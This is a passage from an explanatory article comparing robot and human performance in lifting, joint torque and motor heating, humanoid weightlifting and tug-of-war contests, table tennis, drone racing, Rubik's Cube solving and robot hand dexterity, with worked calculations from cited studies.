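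The formula, as given by the reference site Medical Algorithms, multiplies the 23 kilograms by six factors, none larger than 1. The horizontal factor is 25 divided by the distance in centimetres from the ankles to the hands. The others cover the starting height, the distance raised, twisting, frequency and grip. If a worker lifts a box from a pallet 15 centimetres off the floor to a shelf at 115 centimetres, with hands 40 centimetres in front of the ankles, the first three factors are 0.625, 0.82 and 0.865. The limit is then 10.2 kilograms before any reduction for twisting, frequency or a poor grip. Dividing the actual load by the limit gives a "lifting index", which later studies validated as a measure of risk, according to NIOSH (2021).

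British guidance follows the same pattern. For men, it suggests at most 25 kilograms at elbow height close to the body and 15 at arm's length, according to a table reproduced by the training firm Praxis42. People who lift while seated lose the help of their legs, and *Simple manual handling risk filters*, from the British safety regulator HSE, lowers the value to 5 kilograms for men and 3 for women.

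Atlas's sustained 30 kilograms is above all of these limits. But the limits are meant to protect people's backs, and many healthy workers can lift well over 23 kilograms when they have to. So the best humanoid ratings are already above what an employer should ask of a person all day, but only about a tenth of what the strongest person can lift once. The sheet also omits how far from its body Atlas can hold the 30 kilograms, which matters a great deal.

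### Torque at the shoulder

A 20-kilogram box weighs 196 newtons, so holding it 0.6 metres in front of the shoulder produces a torque of about 118 newton-metres. A 4-kilogram arm with its centre of mass halfway along adds another 12, for a total of 130. If two such arms share the box, each shoulder must supply about 71 newton-metres.

Pulling the 20-kilogram box in from 60 centimetres to 25 cuts its share of the torque from 118 newton-metres to 49. Weightlifters keep the bar close for the same reason. For a person lifting at 60 centimetres, the NIOSH formula gives a limit of 9.6 kilograms even if everything else about the lift is ideal, so the box would be about twice the limit.

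### What gears give and take

Small electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, so engineers add gears. Ignoring friction, a gear ratio of N multiplies the torque by N and divides the speed by N. With a ratio of 60 to 1, a motor that produces 2 newton-metres at 3,000 revolutions per minute can apply 120 newton-metres to a joint. The joint then turns at 50 revolutions per minute, or 300 degrees per second, which is fast enough for most lifting.

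Another drawback of gears is that they multiply the inertia (resistance to a change in rotation) of the rotor, the spinning part of the motor, by N squared at the joint. When the joint speeds up, the rotor has to speed up N times as much, and the gears multiply the torque this takes by N again. With a ratio of 60, a rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kilogram-metres squared adds 3,600 times that at the joint, or 0.36. The 4-kilogram arm, treated as a uniform rod 0.6 metres long, has an inertia of 0.48. Doubling the ratio to 120 would double the arm's strength and halve its speed, but it would also raise the inertia added by the rotor to 1.44, three times that of the arm.

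A robot arm with a high gear ratio can lift heavy loads with a small motor, but it is hard to push back. If it hits a shelf, the shelf has to stop both the arm and the motor's spinning rotor, and the gear teeth take the shock. Running robots need legs that swing quickly and give way when the foot lands, so their designers tend to choose low ratios and large motors. No single ratio suits both running and lifting, which is one reason to doubt that a robot that sprints well will also lift well.

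### Heat and the difference between peak and sustained strength

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to the current through its windings, while the heat in the windings rises with the square of the current. Doubling the torque therefore produces four times the heat. A motor holding a box in place does no mechanical work, but unless a brake takes the load, it needs the full current and turns all the electrical energy it draws into heat.

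Suppose a motor can shed 50 watts of heat indefinitely. At three times its continuous torque, it produces 450 watts of heat, 400 more than it can shed. If that excess stays in 0.2 kilograms of copper, the windings warm by about 5 °C per second and use up an 80 °C margin in about 15 seconds. The robot then has to put down its load or risk burning the insulation.

Real actuators show a similar gap. Benjamin Katz designed one for the Mini Cheetah, MIT's small four-legged robot, and reported 17 newton-metres at peak and 6.9 continuously. The peak is 2.5 times the continuous torque and produces about six times the heat. Atlas's instant load is 1.7 times its sustained load, which would mean almost three times the heat if the arms weighed nothing. Boston Dynamics doesn't say how long "instant" lasts, and balance or gear wear may limit the load as much as heat does.

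### The contests in Beijing

Balance also limits how much a humanoid can hold in front of it. If Atlas stood with its own weight over its ankles and held 30 kilograms 0.6 metres in front of them, the combined centre of mass would move forward by 15 centimetres. With 50 kilograms, it would move forward by 21 centimetres, which is past the toes if the feet reach 20 centimetres ahead of the ankles. The robot would then have to lean back or bring the load closer to stay upright.

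Loss of balance ended at least one attempt at the first humanoid weightlifting contest, on 24 August 2026. Four robots entered the heavyweight class, which opened at 15 kilograms. One picked up the bar, lurched forward and fell headfirst into the judges' table, according to EssentiallySports' *Wild Scenes as Robot Taken Out of Competition by Stretcher* (2026). Two others lifted 15 kilograms. NDTV's *Weightlifting Robot Loses Balance, Crashes Into Judges' Table* (2026) reports that the winner, from a joint team of X-Humanoid and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, lifted 16 kilograms overhead.

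Ding Gang, who leads motion control at X-Humanoid, says in Global Times' *Precision and power* (2026), "If it can lift 15 kilograms, it can lift 20." The contest results offer little support for this, since only one of the four robots got past 15. Still, lifting 16 kilograms overhead is a different test from Atlas's sustained 30 kilograms, because raising a bar overhead lifts the centre of mass and takes the arms through positions where the load is far from the shoulder, while a factory robot can keep a box against its chest.

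Tug-of-war debuted the next day. Pairs of robots pulled against each other in a 12-metre lane for up to two minutes, and a pair lost if either robot touched the ground with anything but its feet. The rules banned spikes. Xingzhe Taishan, a 39-kilogram robot from the Shandong company Yobotics, won the class for robots under 40 kilograms using the sideways stance of human athletes. Its makers say it pulled without human intervention. In the class from 40 to 80 kilograms, the Tiangong team beat the joint team that had won the weightlifting, according to Xinhua's *机器人拔河* (2026).

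An engineer on the losing team told Global Times that one of its robots can pull with about 500 newtons in the laboratory, three times the weight of the winning barbell. In a tug-of-war, though, grip matters as much as motor strength. An 80-kilogram robot weighs 785 newtons, so it needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.64 to pull with 500 newtons. Rubber on a dry floor often gives only a little more than that. Once the pull exceeds the available friction, a stronger motor would only make the feet slide. The team's robot wore a vest that served partly as ballast, which increases grip.

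Ding considers tug-of-war harder than weightlifting because the opponent keeps changing the force. His team split the control between the upper body, which senses the direction of the pull, and the lower body, which moves to cancel it. He adds that the hand has a load limit, so a robot has to spread a force of 400 to 500 newtons through its whole body.

No single Tiangong robot has been shown to both outrun Bolt and lift the 16 kilograms. Global Times credits the sprints, jumps and lifts to "one set of hardware", which can't be literally true if the sprinters ran without wrists or hands, as Scott Walter described, while the joint team's puller had a customized hand for heavy loads. The robots may share motors and a basic design.

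### Muscle compared with motors

A muscle pulls hard over a short distance, and the skeleton converts that pull into speed. The biceps, for instance, attaches about 4.5 centimetres from the elbow, while the hand is some 35 centimetres away, so holding 20 kilograms in one hand with the forearm level takes a pull of about 1,500 newtons, almost eight times the weight. Motors work in nearly the opposite way, spinning fast and using gears to convert speed into torque.

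Muscle also loses force quickly as it shortens faster. The British physiologist A. V. Hill measured this in frog muscle in 1938, and on his curve a muscle shortening at half its top speed pulls with about a sixth of its maximum force. An electric motor at a fixed voltage loses torque in proportion to its speed, so at half its top speed it still has half its maximum torque. This favours motors in fast, repeated movements such as sprinting, and muscles in slow, heavy lifts.

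Robots and people differ less in power per kilogram. Human muscle produces a few hundred watts per kilogram in a short burst, and a good robot actuator with its gearbox also produces several hundred. The amount of muscle a person has and its distribution in the body better explain the difference in lifting. Muscle makes up about 40% of a typical young man's mass, and large groups of it work together at the hips and knees. Atlas has to divide its motors among 56 degrees of freedom and also carry a battery, computers and a frame.

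A motor and gearbox running at a suitable speed turn perhaps 70 to 90% of the energy they use into work, while muscle turns roughly a quarter into work at best. Neither does any mechanical work when holding still, so both efficiencies fall to zero.

People still have an advantage in compliance, the ability to give way under force. Tendons stretch when a foot lands and return most of the energy in the next push, and muscles can stiffen or relax a joint from moment to moment. Engineers imitate this with low gear ratios and fast force control, or with a series elastic actuator, which has a spring between the gearbox and the limb. The spring absorbs shocks and lets the robot measure force from how far the spring bends, but it makes precise, fast movement harder. Xataka reports that NineRay uses joints of this type in the RayNex G3.

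### Battery life and a working day

Atlas runs for four hours on a charge, or two with heavy lifting. It can change its own battery in three minutes, and a pack takes an hour and a half to charge, according to Boston Dynamics. In an eight-hour shift of heavy lifting, it would need three changes. These would take nine minutes plus the walks to the charging station, which is less than a worker's lunch break. Two packs would be enough, because one charges faster than the other runs down. Galbot, a Beijing company, claims that its S1 factory robot runs for up to eight hours on a charge and can carry a continuous load of 50 kilograms with its two arms (Galbot, 2026).

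Very little of the energy goes into raising the load. The Atlas sheet gives no battery capacity, but Figure AI and Tesla have each announced packs of about 2.3 kilowatt-hours for their humanoids. With a pack that size, Atlas would draw about 575 watts in ordinary use and 1,150 with heavy lifting. Raising 300 30-kilogram boxes an hour by a metre takes an average of 25 watts, about 4% of the extra 575 watts. Most of the rest would go into heat in the motor windings, friction in the gears and the movement of the robot's own limbs. Better brakes or springs to hold the load might extend the working time more than a slightly larger battery would.

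People do much better than robots away from a charging station. A kilogram of body fat stores about 10 kilowatt-hours, while a kilogram of battery pack stores about 0.2. Even though muscle is inefficient, the fat yields roughly fifteen times as much work as the battery.

### Is torque density rising?

Torque density is the turning force an actuator gives per kilogram of its own mass, and it largely determines how strong a robot can be without becoming too heavy to move. Katz's 2018 actuator, which weighed 0.48 kilograms, gave about 35 newton-metres per kilogram at peak and 14 continuously. In 2023 Unitree advertised a peak of 189 newton-metres per kilogram for its H1 humanoid, apparently about five times the peak of Katz's actuator.

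The difference in torque per kilogram may come mostly from gearing. Katz used a ratio of only 6 to 1 because he wanted a fast leg that gives way on landing. Tripling that ratio with the same motor would nearly triple the torque per kilogram, allowing for the weight of the extra gears, but would cut the speed to a third. Peak figures also depend on how many seconds the maker allows before the windings overheat, which makers seldom state. These figures come from product announcements and single measurements, so they don't establish a trend. That would require testing successive actuators for the torque they can hold indefinitely, at a stated speed and winding temperature, and weighing them with their gearboxes.

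Announced payloads don't show a steady rise either. In early 2025, a Wuhan company said its 95-kilogram "Labourer" could carry 40 to 60 kilograms, while two well-known American humanoids managed about 25, according to The News Chronicle's *Chinese Robot Lifts 132 Pounds, Pushing Humanoid Limits*. Atlas's figures from a year later are no higher than the Labourer's. Weightlifting at the Beijing Games would be a better measure, but there has been only one contest so far, so the 16 kilograms can't yet be compared with another result.

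## Can robots beat people at tasks that need fast reactions?

Robots have beaten professional table-tennis players and champion drone pilots, though people still win some of these contests. A purpose-built machine has solved a Rubik's Cube in about a tenth of a second. Electronic sensors and controllers can respond about ten times faster than human nerves, but robots can still react slowly, as the robot sprinters' slow start in Beijing showed.

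### Where the time goes

A robot's reaction time, or latency, is the sum of the delays in its sensors, computer and actuators. In a racket sport, the robot then has to move its racket to the ball, and how long that takes depends on the distance and how fast the arm can accelerate.

Ace is a table-tennis robot from Sony AI, a research arm of the Japanese electronics company. It takes 10.2 milliseconds to perceive the ball, according to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives the robot's end-to-end delay as 20.2 milliseconds. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, by Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), found that its motor drives lag their commands by less than 6 milliseconds. If these figures describe the same version of the robot, computing and communication take about 4 milliseconds.

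Sony AI estimates the equivalent delay for elite players at roughly 230 milliseconds. The eye needs tens of milliseconds to turn light into nerve signals, the brain must recognise the event and choose a response, and the muscles then need time to build force. People respond faster to sound, which is one reason Bolt could leave the blocks 146 milliseconds after the gun.

Comparing reaction times makes people look slower than they are in a match. Reaction-time tests use a signal that the person can't predict, but a table-tennis player watches the opponent's arm and starts moving before the ball is hit. "Reaction time" can also mean different things. *HITTER* (2025) reports that a humanoid returned smashes with 0.42 seconds of reaction time, but that is the time from the opponent's hit to the robot's, including the swing.

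### One table-tennis return

A table tennis table is 2.74 metres long. If both players hit the ball half a metre behind their own end, it travels about 3.74 metres between rackets. At an average of 15 metres per second, that takes 0.249 seconds. Mukai and colleagues note that flight times in the sport are often shorter.

A player who waited for the hit and then took 230 milliseconds to react would have 19 milliseconds left to swing, enough to move a racket 19 centimetres at 10 metres per second. Ace would have 229 milliseconds. The ball travels 3.45 metres while the player reacts, but only 30 centimetres while Ace does. Ace can therefore correct its swing after the bounce, while the player has to choose a swing before the bounce by predicting where the ball will go.

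Most shots leave more time. In matches between top players, an average of 0.66 seconds passes between the opponent's hit and the player's own, according to measurements that Mukai and colleagues cite. After reaction time, a person has 0.43 seconds left and Ace has 0.64, only about one and a half times as long. Players can also gain a tenth of a second by standing another 1.5 metres back from the table, if the ball speed is the same.

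### Table tennis

In 2024 D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an industrial arm on rails against 29 people at table tennis. It won all of its matches against beginners, 55% of those against intermediate players and none against advanced players. The arm couldn't serve, and the stronger players noticed that it handled backspin badly.

Ace is a custom-built arm with eight degrees of freedom, also on rails. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players, who had trained for more than ten years and practised about 20 hours a week, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). It lost both matches against professionals but took one game. With more training and some stronger motors, it played eight professionals in early 2026. The results below come from Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Men and women have separate world rankings.

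| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takako Nagao | 195 (women) | 17 February | 100% | No |
| Maki Shiomi | 32 (women) | 26 February | 75% | No |
| Daito Ono | 296 (men) | 4 March | 0% | No |
| Maki Shiomi | 32 (women) | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Shunsuke Okano | 179 (men) | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 25 March | 100% | Yes |
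| Tonin Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 25 March | 33% | Yes |
| Fumiya Igarashi | 211 (men) | 25 March | 50% | Yes |
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 21 April | 100% | Yes |

Mukai and colleagues write that Ace beat eight of nine professionals, but the table shows seven of eight. They may have counted Shiomi twice.

Ace did much better against the women than against the men. Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but around 50th among men, because men with more power or a better serve could break through its defence. Ace never beat Ono, whose best ranking was the lowest of the eight, so playing style probably matters too.

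Faster sensing explains more of these wins than faster movement. Sony's engineers based their robot Ace's target racket speed of 20 metres per second on elite smashes, and its arm reaches 22. A full swing and return takes it 0.8 seconds, while two Japanese league players got their interval between shots down to 0.67 seconds in a match rally. Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals but with much less spin. But it had time to get into position. Hirano said it always seemed to be waiting for the ball and made no mistakes in a steady rally.

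Better decisions seem to have contributed little to Ace's performance. The software varies its shots using nine combinations of aim and spin, and Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says its tactics and strategy could still improve.

Ace scores some points without having to react. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 21% of the robot's serves score directly. A computer plans each serve in simulation, and the arm then runs the motion without correcting it. The serve can spin the ball at 550 radians per second, or about 88 turns per second.

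Ace also has equipment that human players don't. Nine cameras around the court track the ball's position, and three more sensors measure its spin, which a person has to judge by eye. The Durango Herald reports that John Billingsley, a retired mechatronics professor, told AP that Sony had used "sledgehammer techniques" and that a two-eyed human would struggle against so many cameras. Ace moves on rails, so it doesn't have to keep its balance. An automatic feeder supplies the ball for one-handed serves, and the players don't change ends.

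The matches are weak evidence of how well people could adapt to Ace. Sony AI says all the professionals were new to it, whereas its training had included shots from earlier matches, some of them against other professionals. Shiomi is the only professional listed twice, and she did worse the second time. With more practice, opponents might find weaknesses. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, says that Ace tends to hit the ball too soon after the bounce, which may limit its variety, and that its returns of extreme smashes can overshoot the table.

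Humanoids are well behind Ace at table tennis. The *HITTER* robot returned 24 of 26 balls thrown to it and sustained a 106-shot rally with a person, but a cooperative rally is much easier than a match. The robot also relied on external motion-capture cameras. In 2025, a four-legged robot with an arm, built at ETH Zurich, used its own camera to play badminton with amateurs, in rallies of up to ten shots.

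### Drone racing

In drone racing, pilots steer drones through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. In 2019, people were still much faster than autonomous drones. The professional pilot Gabriel Kocher flew a competition course in 6 seconds, according to *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), while the best autonomous drone took 12.

Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich raced their drone Swift against three champion human pilots, who had a week to practise on the course. Swift won 15 of 25 races, the team reported in *Nature* in 2023. It took about 40 milliseconds to react, compared with 220 for the pilots. At 20 metres per second, Swift would fly 0.8 metres before responding, and a human-piloted drone would fly 4.4 metres.

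Swift gained time through quicker starts and tighter turns, despite a lower top speed. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) calculated from the recordings that Swift's best lap took 5.11 seconds with a top speed of 19.4 metres per second, while the best human lap took 5.19 seconds with a top speed of 21.5. Swift had learned to fly this way by practising the known course many times in simulation, so its choice of line was largely settled before the race. Eight of its ten losses followed collisions with a gate or the opponent.

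Swift carried its own sensors, but its team had used motion-capture cameras at the track to correct the drone's model of its own errors. Bosello and colleagues, at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, tested how much such help matters. They gave the champion Minchan Kim a drone with the same weight distribution as theirs, with lead replacing the computer. On a track with motion capture, their drone averaged 4.65 seconds a lap using only its own sensors, and Kim averaged 4.71. This difference is very weak evidence that their drone was faster, because it flew only six such laps and Kim would also have averaged 4.65 without a single 15.75-second lap among his 196.

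Kim won in a hangar without motion capture, averaging 5.80 seconds a lap to the drone's 6.02. His best lap was 5.05 seconds and the drone's was 5.92. The drone's lap times varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.06 seconds compared with Kim's 0.40. The drone crashed four times, including three collisions with Kim, who kept flying after two of them.

An autonomous drone first beat human champions in an independently organised race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers banned external tracking and limited each autonomous drone to one forward-facing camera and its motion sensors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how a drone from Delft University of Technology knocked out three human champions over two laps of an 11-gate course. The competition took place on 11 and 12 April, although *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin,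 2026) dates the race to November.

None of the three champions finished their heat against the Delft drone, and neither side has a recorded time in the final. The drone was still faster than the pilots. It won its semifinal in 16.59 seconds, while the best human time in the knockout was 19.14 seconds. Pilots may have flown cautiously in some heats, because two other autonomous drones failed to finish and lost to people who took more than 23 seconds.

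The Delft team's faster control programs crashed more often. One that flew the course in about 17 seconds completed five of seven flights, while the most reliable took about 23 seconds and completed 88% of its 43 flights. All the programs relied on a map of the gates and on the gates' rectangular shape, whereas people adapt to new shapes without training. The drone also couldn't detect other drones, and in a race against three other autonomous drones, it hit one and came third.

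Kim raced TII's drone again in Abu Dhabi in January 2026. The drone had set the event's fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Kim often let it lead, flew cleanly behind it and waited for a mistake, according to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره* (2026). Kim and the drone had won four races each when the drone hit a gate in the deciding race and couldn't recover.

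Aisha AlShehhi, a TII researcher, told the paper that Kim could recover from a crash but TII's drone could not. She added that unfamiliar lighting can interfere with the drone's camera and turbulence from a nearby drone can disturb its sensors. So far, autonomous drones have done best on known courses in undisturbed air, while people have done better when something goes wrong.

### The Rubik's Cube

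In April 2025, a machine built by four Purdue University students solved a scrambled Rubik's Cube in 0.103 seconds, less time than most people need to react to a light. A Mitsubishi Electric machine had taken 0.305 seconds a year earlier. The human record in April 2025 was 3.05 seconds.

Any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 turns or fewer. If the Purdue machine used 18, each turn took less than 6 milliseconds, even if photographing the cube and computing the solution took no time. A fast human solver needs 70 to 100 milliseconds a turn and usually makes more turns, because people use memorised patterns instead of searching for a short solution. The shorter solution might make the machine two or three times as fast, and quicker turning explains most of the remaining difference in speed. The timing slightly favours people, because a competitor may study the cube for up to 15 seconds before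 the clock starts, while the machine's time includes photographing it.

Six motors connect directly to the centres of the cube's six faces, so the machine never has to pick up or hold the cube, whereas a robot hand has to grip the cube and turn it at the same time. Someone has to fit the cube to the motors before the machine can solve it. The students also strengthened the inside of the cube so that it would survive the speed.

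## How close are robot hands to human hands?

The best robot hands can now screw in a light bulb or tighten a screw with their fingers, though they do this far more reliably when a person guides them. They have nearly as many joints as human hands, but are much further behind in touch, durability and control of what happens when a finger makes or breaks contact.

### What a human hand does

The human hand has about 24 degrees of freedom, according to *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues, 2025). The thumb and each finger have four, and the rest come from the palm, which can hollow slightly. More than 30 muscles move the hand. The largest are in the forearm and pull on the fingers through tendons, which keeps the hand light. Bending one finger tends to move its neighbours, especially under load.

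A strong young man can squeeze with about 660 newtons, roughly the weight of a 67-kilogram person. Precise work takes far less force, often only a few newtons, and depends more on the skin.

The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, according to research cited in Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). There are four main kinds. Merkel cells respond to steady pressure and can resolve details of about half a millimetre, while Ruffini endings respond when the skin stretches. Meissner corpuscles pick up vibrations of about 3 to 40 hertz, including the faint ones an object makes as it starts to slip. Pacinian corpuscles respond to faster vibrations, up to 500 hertz or more, and let a person feel what the far end of a tool is touching.

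Because people can feel a slip, they can hold things lightly and tighten their grip only when necessary. A nerve signal from the fingertip travels at 35 to 70 metres per second, so it covers a metre in 14 to 29 milliseconds, and the whole correction takes a little under 100 milliseconds. If friction on a cup falls a tenth short of its weight, the cup accelerates downward at about 1 metre per second squared. It slides 3 millimetres in 80 milliseconds, and a tighter grip can still stop it. With no friction, it would fall 3 centimetres in that time.

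People with numbed fingertips grip much harder than they need to, drop things more often and rely more on their eyes, as Kota, Reardon and Colgate note in *The Missing Touch* (2026).

### Joints, sensors and wear

Robot hands come close to the human hand in degrees of freedom. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the five-fingered SharpaWave hand, which has 22 degrees of freedom, and the four-fingered LEAP Hand, which has 16. *MIDAS Hand* (2026) describes a low-cost research hand with 16 degrees of freedom, 13 of them driven by motors. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, a long-established research model, has 20 driven degrees of freedom, according to *The Role of Touch* (2025).

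Some robot touch sensors record far more detail than skin does. Kota and colleagues used one made by GelSight, in which a small camera films the inside of a soft gel pad as objects dent it. Each image has 240 by 320 pixels, compared with about 1,000 receptors in a human fingertip. But the sensor takes 30 images a second, so it can only follow vibrations below 15 hertz and misses much of what people feel when an object slips or a tool touches something. It also covers only the fingertip. Many robot hands have no touch sensing at all.

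| Property | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | About 24 | 16 (LEAP Hand, MIDAS Hand) to 22 (SharpaWave) |
| Mass, including forearm | About 1.7 kg in a 75 kg person | About 4.3 kg (Shadow) |
| Sensing points at a fingertip | About 1,000 | 76,800 pixels (GelSight) |
| Fastest vibration sensed | 500 Hz or more | Under 15 Hz (GelSight at 30 images a second) |
| Wear | Skin renews itself | Sensor skin failed after 2,000 to 4,000 grasps (ORCA) |

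The durability figure comes from *ORCA* (2025), which describes an inexpensive open-source hand. The silicone skin over the sensors degraded on two fingertips after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, and sensor wires snapped in three fingertips after about 4,500 to 7,000. Figure AI's robots sorted about 1,270 parcels an hour in their contest with Aimé Gérard. At that pace, with one grasp per parcel, the first skin would degrade in under two hours and the first wire would snap in under four. Gérard's fingers also blistered, but human skin can repair itself.

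Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Factories mostly use suction cups and grippers with two parallel jaws. The German company Schunk alone sells more than 1,000 types of these grippers. Simple designs have also won competitions. Fabisch and colleagues note that a suction system won the first Amazon Picking Challenge, a warehouse-picking contest, and that a hook powered by the wearer's body won a race for people with arm prostheses.

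Copying the human hand more closely may not be the best way to improve robot hands. In a review of 125 papers, Fabisch and colleagues found that simpler mechanisms were enough to move an object within the hand, although more complex hands had performed a wider range of tasks. A hand can also be more dexterous than the usual human one, since people born with six working fingers can tie their shoelaces with one hand.

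### How fingers turn a screwdriver

Turning an object within one hand usually takes finger gaiting, in which the fingers take turns letting go, much as legs do in walking. To turn an upright screwdriver with a thumb and two fingers, a hand goes through these steps:

1. All three grip the handle and turn it until their joints near the end of their range, perhaps after 30 degrees.
2. One finger lifts off while the other two digits hold the handle.
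3. The free finger moves back and presses on the handle again.
4. The other two do the same in turn, and then all three turn the handle again.

A full turn at 30 degrees per stroke takes 12 strokes and 36 lifts. The hand completes a full turn about 70% of the time if 99% of lifts succeed, and about 96% of the time if 99.9% do.

Lifting a finger off a held object is risky because the remaining contacts have little friction to spare. Suppose a screwdriver weighs 200 grams, or 1.96 newtons, and the thumb and one finger each press on it with 3 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each contact can support up to 1.5 newtons, for a total of 3 newtons. If a film of oil cuts the coefficient to 0.3, the total falls to 1.8 newtons and the screwdriver slides out.

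A small error in position can have the same effect. If the finger lands 5 millimetres higher than the thumb on a handle 3 centimetres wide, the two pushes no longer line up and tend to tip the screwdriver. Friction must then resist the tipping as well as the weight, and the load on one contact rises from 0.98 newtons to 1.48, just under its limit. With an error of 6 millimetres, that contact slips. Squeezing harder would help, but a finger that lifts or lands late would then leave a larger unbalanced force on the object.

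Li and colleagues saw failures of this kind on real hands. Sometimes a finger that should have lifted stayed wedged against the object while the others kept moving, and the unbalanced force threw the object out of the hand. This happened most with a rabbit-shaped object, which has hollows that can catch a finger. Sometimes a hammer blow shifted the hammer in the hand, and the controller couldn't recover because its training had included no impacts. The hand also sometimes kept trying for a new grip without moving the object. The team attributes this to the lack of touch sensing, without which the controller couldn't tell whether a finger was pressing on the object or sliding past it.

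### From the cube to the light bulb

In 2019 OpenAI trained a Shadow hand to solve a Rubik's Cube one-handed. A standard algorithm chose the moves, and a neural network trained in simulation controlled the fingers. The hand solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 face turns, but only 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26. That 20% success rate implies about 94% reliability per turn. The Purdue machine that solved a cube in a tenth of a second didn't have to manipulate it with fingers, because its motors were fixed to the cube.

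Li and colleagues report some of the best results since then, although a person was guiding the hand. In this approach, called shared autonomy, the operator's movements set targets for the robot's fingertips and for the object's position and angle, and a learned controller selects which contacts to make and break to reach them. They trained the controller in simulation on about 50 minutes of recorded human movements for each object. During training they randomly froze some of the joint commands so that the controller would still work with motors that don't respond exactly as simulated.

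The SharpaWave hand succeeded in 75% of tries across seven tasks, with 15 tries per task. It turned a block or a cylinder to a set angle and put it down in 80% of tries. It picked up a screwdriver, tightened a screw and put the tool back in 73%. It screwed a light bulb into its socket, unscrewed it and put it down in 87%.

In a separate test, the controller moved objects to one random position after another without an operator. Holding a cylinder, the LEAP Hand reached 97.6% of its targets and averaged 41 in a row before failing. With a rectangular block, it reached 92.3% but averaged only 12 in a row. A target counted as reached if the object came within a loose tolerance of 2 centimetres and 20 degrees.

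The conditions were also easier than in a workshop. The team wrapped the objects in medical bandage tape to increase friction, and a motion-capture system continuously tracked the object's position. Each object needed its own controller. The paper's title includes "human-level", but the team compared the hand with other robot methods, not with people using their bare hands. The hand failed with the light bulb one time in eight, which is more often than most adults would expect to fail.

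### The teleoperation test

Teleoperation can help show which part of a robot limits its performance. If a person can do a task by controlling the robot, as in the earlier shirt-folding example, the hardware is good enough for that task. If the person fails, the cause may be the hand, its sensing, or the link between the person and the robot.

The bulb task shows how much that link matters. The SharpaWave hand screwed in the bulb in 2 of 15 tries with a conventional system that copied the operator's finger positions, and in all 15 with the learned controller, so the hand itself was capable of the task. Li and colleagues also trained an autonomous policy on 50 guided demonstrations, and it succeeded in 7 of 15 tries. Four of its eight failures occurred while it was lining up the bulb with the socket. In a hammering task, the guided hand drove in the nails in all 15 tries, while the autonomous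 policy succeeded in 11 with larger nails and a soft foam target. The autonomous policies used ordinary cameras instead of motion capture, so poorer information about the object's position may explain part of the difference.

Learned assistance doesn't always carry over to other set-ups. *DexterityGen* (2025) reports that its controller let a person perform dexterous skills through an Allegro Hand, another research model, and that in simulation it made badly disturbed policies last 10 to 100 times longer. When Li and colleagues tried the method on the SharpaWave hand, it failed to complete any of their seven tasks. The hand was different, and a rival team may get less out of a method than its inventors do, but the result is a reason for caution about any controller that only its developers have tested.

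Teleoperation is slow even when it succeeds. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), a person picked up a pen by hand in about 7 seconds. The fastest teleoperation method took 31 seconds, more than four times as long, though both succeeded in all 40 tries. Speed also depended on the interface. Handing over a cup took 60 seconds with the fastest method and 98 with virtual-reality controls.

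*TeleDex* (2026) gives times of 7 to 23 seconds for a person doing three tasks by hand, but at a speed suited to teaching a robot. Comparing teleoperation with those times therefore understates how much slower it is than a person working normally.

Kota and colleagues compared a bare human finger with a robot finger, both teleoperated and autonomous, on the same task. The robot finger could move only up and down and back and forth, so it was much simpler than a hand. People rolled a peg forward and back without seeing it, first with their own finger strapped to the device and then through the robot. In some trials, a pad with 32 tiny inflating domes pressed the contact pattern recorded by the robot's sensor onto the operator's fingertip.

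Touch feedback cut the operators' time by 33%, and by 46% in a second task that involved pressing one of two adjacent buttons. It also brought their movements closer to those of a bare finger. The team reports times relative to each person's average, so the results don't show how many times slower teleoperation was than using a bare finger.

Giving the operator touch feedback also improved autonomous control. A policy trained on demonstrations made with touch feedback rolled the peg forward 29% faster than one trained on demonstrations made without it. It needed 13 tries to succeed 12 times, while the other policy needed 19. With so few tries, the difference in reliability could be due to chance, but the difference in speed is better established. Both policies received images from the touch sensor while running, so the improvement came from better demonstrations. Some of a policy's apparent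 limits can therefore come from the operator's lack of touch feedback during demonstrations.

### Can cameras and more data replace touch?

In September 2025 Brooks argued that humanoids would not learn dexterity from the data their makers were collecting. Machine learning had succeeded with speech, images and text, he wrote, but only after engineers converted each raw signal into a form based on how people hear, see or write. Sound recording and photography had shown which parts of the signal people need. Nobody has comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back. Robots that learn from video therefore get data on how hands move but not on the forces and slips that guide them.

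His main example is a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, even though she can still see the match and feel forces through the rest of her hand.

Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. A robot's learned policy usually turns the current sensor readings directly into the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He has a stake in the argument, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

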